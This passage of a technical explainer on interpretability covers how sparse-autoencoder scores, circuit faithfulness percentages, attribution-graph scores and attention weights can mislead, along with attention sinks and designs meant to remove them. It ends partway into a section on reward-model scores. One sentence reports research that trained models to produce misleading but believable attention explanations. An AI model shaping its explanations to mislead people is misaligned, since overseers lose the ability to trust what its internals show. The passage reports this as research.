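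Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.2 when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's state. The autoencoder recovers 98% of the increase caused by replacing the state with zeros if that increase takes the loss to 13, but only 90% if it takes the loss to 5.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that zeroing the running state causes very high loss, so even a poor reconstruction can get a high score. Its 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. The paper therefore also reports how much pretraining compute (the calculation used in a model's initial training) a model would need to match GPT-4's loss when GPT-4 uses the autoencoder's reconstruction, which was 10% of GPT-4's own pretraining compute.

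The compute figure doesn't depend on the ablated loss. If ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.2, the reconstruction in the example would match a model with a tenth of the compute, whether zeroing gave a loss of 13 or 5. The figure's baseline is instead the relation between compute and loss for comparable models. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute, and a figure of 10% doesn't mean that the autoencoder lost 90% of what GPT-4 can do.

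### Variance explained

Variance explained, another common score, measures how closely the reconstruction matches the internal state itself. It has the same form as loss recovered, but the baseline is an autoencoder that always outputs the average state. The denominator is the total variation in the state, and a single direction can account for nearly all of it.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the state at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction $U$ splits into two parts:

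$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{direction}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Autoencoders reproduce the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the unexplained variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all the other directions together make up only about 0.11% of the variance. The autoencoders left 33% of that unexplained, but this is only 0.04% of the total, so they scored 99.96% for variance explained.

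One fix is to report a separate score for everything outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan also removed that direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards, which cut the error in the rest by 33.9% for Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested.

The same direction distorts rankings of features by importance, measured as the rise in loss when one feature is set to zero. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. Choosing 50 features at random would have left 19 to 27 unmatched. Delisle and Tan explain that many different sets of features can rebuild the dominant direction if their other parts cancel out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and raises the loss. A large rise can therefore come from how one autoencoder happened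 to divide up the state.

### One circuit, many percentages

The choice of ablation affects a circuit's own score as well as the denominator of the percentage, because researchers replace everything outside the circuit with ablated values.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for choosing between two names. Its published faithfulness score of 87% is the circuit's logit difference between the names divided by the full model's. This ratio assumes that the ablated model's logit difference is zero, meaning that it finds the two names equally likely. The original evaluation ablated whole components, replaced their activations with averages over other prompts, and left the circuit's components intact only at specified token positions. Each row of the table changes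 one of these choices.

| Change in the method | Effect on the percentage |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position outside the circuit's components, without singling out positions | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the ablated values | Higher |
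| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

The last row concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. When the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero, the percentage can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

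The choice of which connections to keep can matter even more. On a copying task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared keeping only a circuit's selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection of the components where those connections start. The second method raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It tests a larger circuit than the one the search algorithm selected, so its score doesn't apply to the smaller one.

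The ablated model's score depends on how the model is ablated. Miller and colleagues also examined a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing all of the model's internal values with averages reduced its accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Replacing them with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced it to 0%, because those values favor a wrong answer. An accuracy of 33% is therefore no improvement on the ablated model's accuracy under the first method, but is a third of the way from it to perfect accuracy under the second.

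Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single correct ablation, because each kind defines a different task. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true circuit was available. One connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not when the ablation substitutes values from another input, which preserves it. Three search algorithms had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the true circuit using the same ablation as the search.

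In the two-names task, zero-ablating the rest of the model tests whether the circuit can determine both that a name should come next and which name it should be. Mean ablation over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names. Readers need to know which of these tasks the circuit had to do to interpret its percentage score.

Researchers also use a percentage as a cut-off and call the smallest circuit above it "the" circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used the two-names task to compare an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs. At 85% faithfulness, the two models' circuits were the same size. Between 85% and 95%, the ordinary model's faithfulness rose slowly as its circuit grew, so it needed a much larger circuit to reach 95%, while the other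 model's faithfulness kept rising steeply. A claim that one model has a simpler circuit can therefore depend on the cut-off.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs by replacing a model's MLP layers with features. The features don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so each graph also has error nodes that supply the difference. Two percentage scores measure how much of the influence on the output comes through features and how much originates in errors.

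Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the calculation in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They divide the absolute value of each effect on a node by the total of these values, so that the node's input shares sum to one. The strength of a path through the graph is the product of the shares along it. The replacement score is the total strength of all paths from the words of the prompt to the output. The completeness score is the average non-error share of the nodes' direct inputs, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

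Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, while the feature gets 75% from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. The completeness score is higher because it gives credit for partly explained steps:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} = 0.78$$

The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8. In one real graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, using features that can each write to many later layers. With features that each write to only one layer, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Graphs built from these single-layer features have longer paths, which give errors more chances to enter.

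Both scores are shares of a total that the method defines. Because the method sums absolute values, that total differs from the node's actual input. If features contribute +10 and −9 to a node and an error contributes +1, the features' share is 19/20, or 95%. But the node's net input is 2, so removing the error would halve it.

The total also leaves out anything the method holds fixed. When the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the most important step, in which the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. A high score on such a graph would be no evidence that it contains the interesting part of the computation.

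A high score shows that most of the influence in the substitute model passes through features that a person can inspect, which makes the graph a good source of hypotheses to test on the original model. It does not show that the original works the way the graph does. The graph's output matches the original's exactly because the error nodes guarantee it. Without them, the features Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model produced the same top token on only about half of their test prompts. When they changed internal values in the original model and in the substitute with error nodes, the effects one layer later were fairly similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

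### Pruning a graph to 80%

An unpruned graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the connections that carry about 98% of the influence among the remaining nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500.

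The paper describes its thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the graphs readable without losing important paths. For one prompt, it reports the results other thresholds would give, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Going from 80% to 95% more than quadruples the number of nodes. The percentage doesn't show whether the discarded 20% is unimportant clutter or includes a mechanism spread over many weak nodes, which this kind of pruning removes first.

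### Random circuits of the same size

Zero on a percentage scale usually means that the circuit does no better than the ablated model. To find out whether the circuit is better than an arbitrary one, researchers can score random sets of connections of the same size.

Punzo and colleagues compared the animacy circuits they found in four models with random sets. At the size where each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it scored 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points higher than the random sets.

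Random circuits sometimes do better than the ablated model. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice exams, on a faithfulness scale where one would expect them to score 0. If a random circuit scores 0.15, a circuit that scores 0.60 has covered (0.60 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 53%, of the distance from the random circuit to the full model.

Random circuits are easy to beat, however, because a useful circuit needs unbroken paths from input to output. In the largest of the five Pythia models that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested on the copying task, the circuit used to set the search threshold contained 2.6% of all connections. A random set of that size would contain a given two-connection path less than 0.1% of the time. The comparison therefore shows that not every set of that size would work, but it doesn't rule out that many other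 well-chosen sets would work equally well.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted separate circuits for rare and common words in a copying task. The circuits looked different, but connections found for one group of words also worked for the others. In models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. A near-perfect score, even one far above every random control, therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation or that two different-looking circuits work differently.

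Punzo and colleagues used a more demanding control. They removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections of their GPT-2 circuit and searched the rest of the network for a substitute. The best substitute reached 2.4% faithfulness, compared with 86.2% for the original circuit. This is good evidence that the task depends on those connections, at least under their ablation method.

### Random networks and random features

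A natural control for learned features is an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature and tested whether the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and the reconstruction scores were also similar. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models.

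A random network can preserve patterns already present in text, such as which words occur, so its features may be perfectly readable. Heap and colleagues looked for something a random network would lack by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones most features still responded to one or a few tokens. High readability scores therefore show that people can describe the features, but we need separate evidence that the features reflect learned computation.

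A random model doesn't work as a control for loss recovered, because its loss is very poor whether it uses its own internal state, the reconstruction or zeros. The score's denominator is therefore close to zero, and Heap and colleagues say the score makes sense only for the trained model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The table gives their main comparison between these restricted autoencoders and fully trained ones.

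| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The fully trained autoencoder scores 85% on variance explained when the baseline is the average state, but (0.85 − 0.79)/(1 − 0.79), or 29%, when it is the restricted autoencoder.

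The comparison is less damning than it looks, because "close to a random starting point" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero, so 0.6 leaves considerable room for learning. These autoencoders are therefore more a baseline with restricted learning than a true zero.

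Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. The percentage of variance explained therefore did not show how many features an autoencoder had found, and real models have no list of known features to check against.

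### Comparing methods under one protocol

The best defence of these percentages is that researchers mostly use them to compare methods. If two autoencoders reconstruct the activations of the same layer in the same model and are tested on the same text, they share the same full and ablated losses. Loss recovered then ranks them as the raw loss would, and changing the ablated loss from 13 to 5 can't reverse the order. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, uses metrics designed for comparisons on the same model, but it treats a good trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features as necessary but not sufficient.

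The percentage of loss recovered isn't a sound basis for comparing autoencoders across layers or models. Two autoencoders that each raise the loss by 0.2 can score 98% and 90% if ablation raises it by 10 in one place and by 2 in the other. Readers could see this difference if papers published the original loss, the loss with the autoencoder, and the loss under ablation next to the percentage.

Even with the same model and test prompts, other differences can affect a score. Zhuo and colleagues used the same 100 prompts to compare four ways of training features. The method with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score, 0.589. They attribute this to its larger number of active features per token (452, against 360 or fewer for the others), which gave influence more paths through features. Their own method scored highest, at 0.617, with 360 active features per token, so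 its lead over the second-place method can't come from having more of them.

Shared benchmarks also need a definition of a good score. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a standard framework for comparing circuit-finding methods across four models and four tasks. One of its two measures favors faithfulness close to 100%, while the other favors the highest faithfulness, so a circuit that overshoots the full model can score poorly on the first but well on the second. The paper reports different variants of its method for the two measures.

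Even under a fixed protocol, the ranking of circuits depends on the ablation, because ablated values feed into the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this leads to a wrong choice. It compared pairs of circuits with equally many components or connections and checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score also gave better answers on new prompts. In one task, GPT-2 has to complete a date range with a later year. When the ablated values came from other prompts, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs, and those circuits were only 1.2 percentage points worse on average. With zero ablation, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the average gap was 25.5 points.

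However, the test measured "better answers" only while values from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. Part of the increase could therefore come from differences between two kinds of ablation, neither of which reproduces the model's normal operation. The two scores also measure different things, since faithfulness compared whole probability distributions while the test counted answers.

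Neither point explains the errors that occurred when both scores used the same kind of ablation. Among circuits from four existing search methods, 13.2% to 24.4% of choices were wrong in that case. Geng and colleagues then restored selected signals from the intact model for 100 persistent errors, which reversed 96 of them. A fixed protocol makes the comparison repeatable, but the highest-scoring circuit may be the one that works best with the replacement values.

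## Attention weights as a measure of importance

Every attention head in a language model uses a softmax, the same function that turns the model's final logits into probabilities, to divide a total weight of one among the positions in the text. Researchers have often read these attention weights as a measure of each word's importance. This reading can be wrong because a large weight can fall on a vector that contributes almost nothing, and because the weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing to retrieve.

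### How a head computes its weights

At each position, a head multiplies the running internal state by learned matrices to get three vectors. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of position to retrieve from, the key encodes what kind of position this is, and the value holds the information to pass on. The score of position $j$ for the query at position $i$ is a dot product, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

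$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. In models that generate text, the sum covers only the current position and earlier ones. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that this is the same as

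$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is position $j$'s value vector after the output matrix. A position therefore contributes a weight times a vector, and a heatmap of attention shows only the weight. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with a ninth of the weight contributes more than five times as much.

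### Separator tokens in BERT

BERT, a text-reading transformer from 2018, puts a separator token after each passage. Earlier researchers had found that these separators receive very large attention weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through the model and measured both the attention weight $\alpha$ and the length of the weighted vector $\alpha f(x)$. The separators contributed little by the second measure, because their vectors $f(x)$ tended to be short when their weights were large. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

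Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). A heatmap of weights would therefore not show this discounting of common words. In a German-to-English translation model, taking vector lengths into account matched source and target words more accurately than using weights alone, as judged against matches labelled by people. Still, the standard deviation of the lengths was only 22% of their mean in the average head, so weights are much less misleading for most tokens than for separators.

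Vector length is also measured from an arbitrary zero point. BERT adds one learned bias to every value vector and another to the output of the attention layer. Because the attention weights sum to one, adding a vector $u$ to every $f(x_j)$ adds exactly $u$ to the head's output, and subtracting $u$ from the output bias cancels it. The new network makes the same predictions, but its separators have vectors roughly as long as $u$. The differences between the vectors stay the same, and they determine how the output changes when weight moves from one position to another. Many newer models lack these bias terms, so they can't be rewritten in this way.

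### Different weights with the same output

Even when the value vectors are fixed, different attention weights can produce the same head output. For example, if three positions have values of 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has at least two more tokens than the value vectors have entries, infinitely many sets of non-negative weights that sum to one generally give the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so this applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. The range of alternatives shrinks when nearly all the weight is on one position. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the size of the key vectors matters, because the head has to compute its weights from queries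 and keys.

Anyone with access to the network can see which weights it computed, but different weights could have produced the same output, which is a reason not to treat the observed ones as the unique cause. Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights whose product with the value vectors is zero. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak at the separator tokens. The remaining weights can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) tries to fix this with a version that remains a probability distribution.

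The separator's weight affects the output by limiting how much weight is left for other positions, although effective attention treats it as irrelevant. Suppose the separator's vector is zero and the only other position has a vector of length 5. With a weight of 0.9 on the separator and 0.1 on the other position, the output has length 0.5. Equal weights increase the length to 2.5.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

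The best-known debate about attention weights began in 2019 with a kind of network older than the transformer. In this kind of network, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word while updating a memory, produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then combines these vectors into one and passes it to a classifier.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance was about 0.37 with an LSTM and about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately.

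To test the second condition, they kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In a negative review with the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights highlighted "waste". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. On the text classification tasks, they could often find almost maximally different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For patients the model classed as diabetic, however, a few words determined the prediction, and moving weight off them changed it.

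Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set the largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. In models that attend to whole sentences, this left the decision unchanged more than 84% of the time on each of four datasets. Redundancy explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify its topic. But when Serrano and Smith removed inputs one at a time until the decision changed, ranking them by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking them by weight. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

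Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and had searched for new ones separately for each text. For an average movie review, such a search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output, so its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Fixing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on one news dataset only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights there couldn't reveal much.

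They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This also worked, though less dramatically than the text-by-text search. On movie reviews, one of these networks matched the original's F1 score with weights nearly as far from the original's as possible. Finally, they gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation and measured how well it could learn the task.

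| Task | Equal weights | Original LSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short movie reviews | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long movie reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task. The adversary's usually did much worse, though for anemia the adversary had stayed closer to the original weights. A likely reason is that an LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours. Weight on "was" can then give the LSTM information about "waste", but it doesn't help a network that sees only "was". The test therefore shows that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, but not that the LSTM's prediction depended on those words in proportion to their weights.

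By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on much of the evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing and confirmed that a trained network can make the same predictions with very different weights. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their substitute weights. The remaining disagreement was largely over the meaning of "explanation". The weights can provide a plausible account of why a model made its prediction, but not a unique, faithful one.

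Plausibility is a weak standard, though. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models to produce misleading attention maps that people found believable. How easily such models arise also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training on question answering and inference tasks, and it failed to produce different attention weights, but this may be because of the training method rather than because no alternative weights exist.

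### Attention sinks

In transformer language models, a large share of the attention often goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention across the layers of an ordinary model, and 83% in one layer. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in several model families, and that setting it to exactly zero barely affected performance.

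A sink lets a head do nothing on inputs it doesn't respond to. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but puts its weight on the first token on Wikipedia text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this behaviour into a simple task and proves that softmax attention can't solve it without a sink. Each text contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and everywhere else it must output zero.

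The theorem applies to models with one attention layer. As the worst-case error approaches zero, the weight on the first token at every non-trigger position approaches one, with probability as close to one as desired. The proof relies on the head using the same value matrix at every position. If the head put some fixed share of its weight on ordinary tokens when there was no trigger, the value matrix would have to map those tokens to nearly zero to keep the output at zero. The head then couldn't output their average when the trigger came. The first token is the same in every text, so the matrix can map it to zero without losing any information.

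The same argument applies to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that adding a position never raises another position's weight. With several layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. Ran-Milo also constructs a solution without a sink by replacing softmax with ReLU, which doesn't force the weights to sum to one. Small trained models matched both predictions. The proof shows that softmax makes sinks necessary for this kind of task, but not that every sink in a large model serves this purpose.

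In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attention sink in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. In one, the sink has a near-zero value vector, so the head adds almost nothing. In the other, the value vector has an ordinary length, and the head adds roughly the same vector to many positions, which they call broadcasting. The two kinds can look identical on an attention map.

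Setting the value of a broadcasting sink to zero substantially changed the model's later representations, while doing the same to a near-zero sink changed little. Removing the attention to a near-zero sink was much more disruptive than zeroing its value, presumably because the weight then went to positions with real content. The weight on a near-zero sink is therefore important even though the sink itself contributes almost nothing.

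### Designs that let a head abstain

OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned number $b$ for each head, which appears only in the denominator of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights can now total anything between zero and one. With two positions scoring 1 and 0 and $b = 3$, the weights are 0.11 and 0.04. Fu and colleagues show that the total is

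$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_m \exp(s_{im}) - b\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This total acts as a gate on the head's output. An ordinary head with a zero-value first token has the same kind of gate, with the first token's score in place of $b$.

Gated attention, which Alibaba uses in Qwen3-Next, keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by a separately computed sigmoid gate. In a model with 15 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and MMLU accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. In a smaller model extended to 128,000 tokens of context, gating raised the score on a long-context benchmark from 31.7 to 58.8, though the gain had been slight (79.5 to 79.8) at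 32,000 tokens, before the extension. When they restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could at most halve a head's output, the first token's share went back up to 45.1%. This supports the view that attention sinks arise because heads need a way to output almost nothing.

A third approach changes the function that computes the weights. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a separate sigmoid for each position, with no shared total, also reduced sinks. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, propose a rectified softmax:

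$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\max(\exp(s_{ij}) - 1,\ 0)}{\sum_m |\exp(s_{im}) - 1|}$$

Softpick gives weight only to positions with positive scores, but negative scores still enlarge the denominator. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.73, 0 and 0, and if all the scores are negative, the head outputs zero. Models with 340 million parameters performed about as well with softpick as with softmax. At 1.8 billion parameters, softpick was clearly worse, with a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 17.9, compared with 15.1 for softmax.

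Zuhri and colleagues also compared the designs in short training runs of the smaller model. The last column of the table gives the share of heads that put an average weight above 0.3 on the first token.

| Design | Do the weights sum to one? | Effect on the weights of raising all scores equally | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | None | 34.9% |
| Extra term, as in gpt-oss | No | Their total rises | 8.8% |
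| Gated attention | Yes, before the gate | None | 2.0% |
| Softpick | Not necessarily | They can change | 0.0% |

A version of softpick that ignored negative scores in the denominator still had sinks in 25.6% of heads. Its weights could be exactly zero, but they summed to one whenever any score was positive. Allowing zero weights was therefore not enough to eliminate sinks without also relaxing the constraint that the weights sum to one.

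### Whether the weights become easier to interpret

With the extra term, a low total weight shows that a head is mostly inactive, so the analyst doesn't have to recognise a sink. The changing total also makes the lengths of value vectors less arbitrary. Adding $u$ to every value vector now adds $u$ times the total weight to the output, and a fixed bias can't cancel this because the total varies from text to text. The same applies to gated attention, where the gate multiplies $u$.

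In another respect, gated attention makes weights harder to read. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was 0.116, so a weight of 0.9 typically shrinks to about 0.1 before it affects the output. A head whose gate is closed still has weights that sum to one, and they may form a clean and interesting pattern. In an ordinary model, a sink would have shown that the head was inactive, but in a gated model the analyst has to look at the gate.

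Zuhri and colleagues describe softpick's attention maps as "more legible", and over 95% of the weights are exactly zero. A map with few nonzero entries is easier to read, but its largest entries don't necessarily matter most to the output, because the value vectors they multiply can still be short.

Removing one kind of sink can also encourage another. When Fesser and colleagues added gating to a vision transformer, the near-zero sinks they detected fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Gating removed the sinks that contribute nothing but left many more whose meaning the attention map doesn't show. Adding a separate pathway for shared information, with a penalty that pushed the model to use it, reduced broadcasting sinks to 0.53. It isn't clear that language models respond the same way.

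These designs therefore at least partly solve the problem of having to assign weight even when no token is useful to attend to. A weight alone still doesn't measure contribution, which also depends on the value vector and, in gated models, the gate.

### The free shift in raw attention scores

To explain why a head attends to a position, researchers go back to the scores before the softmax. These have the same free constant as logits. Adding a vector $a$ to every key changes each score for query $i$ by $q_i \cdot a/\sqrt{d}$, which is the same for all positions and so cancels. BERT's learned key bias is a vector of this kind, and it has no effect on the weights at all. (In models that rotate keys according to their position, a bias added before the rotation can have an effect.)

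*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced QK attributions to explain attention patterns, which attribution graphs hold fixed. The method writes the internal states at the query and key positions as sums of features. Because the attention score is a dot product, it splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

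In the text about Aunt Sally from the previous section, the largest terms suggested that the relevant heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only where those heads compute their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of certain heads moved their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

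Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not directly explain the attention pattern itself", because positions compete for weight. A term can be large at the chosen position and equally large everywhere else. The terms at other positions are available, but finding the important ones takes manual inspection. In the invented example below, which illustrates this problem, the first three columns of numbers give the score terms at three positions, and the last two give the credit for attending to "Sally" under two baselines.

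| Term | First token | "Sally" | "sad" | "Sally" minus average | "Sally" minus first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present at every position | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt | 0 | 4 | 0 | +2.67 | +4 |
| Attraction to the sink | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Total score | 8 | 9 | 5 | +1.67 | +1 |

The weights are 0.27, 0.72 and 0.01. A reader who looked only at the "Sally" column would attribute the choice mainly to the first term, which has no effect, and would miss that the sink draws attention away from "Sally". Using either baseline corrects both errors.

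*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) uses each query's average score over the visible positions as the baseline and subtracts it from that query's scores. One reason to do this is that a query with a large norm can have high scores with every key, relevant or not. Sinks still show up after centering. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token's centered score averaged about 6.1, compared with 1.5 for a position's score with itself.

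Centering the scores only partly fixes the problem, because the average counts every position equally and depends on the number of positions. If the first token has a centered score of 6.1 and all other positions tie, it gets 64% of the weight among 256 positions but only 30% among 1,024. The difference between two positions' scores avoids this because it doesn't depend on the other positions. In a head with a strong sink, the sink is often the most useful position to compare against, because a position's score relative to the sink largely determines whether the head retrieves anything from it.

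Centering isn't suitable for gpt-oss, where the level of the scores matters. With $b = 3$, scores of 1 and 0 give a total weight of 0.16, while scores of 3 and 2 give 0.58. Both pairs have centered scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so centering hides whether the head is mostly silent or mostly active. Subtracting $b$ from each score keeps that information.

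## Reward scores learned from pairwise comparisons

A reward model has a free constant for every prompt, just as an attention head has one for every query. Developers use reward scores to train language models, to choose among draft answers and to filter training data. Some of these uses don't depend on the constants, but others can give opposite results under two sets of constants that fit the reward model's training data equally well.

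### One constant for each prompt

Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that a judge preferred, and a response $y^-$ that the judge rejected. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

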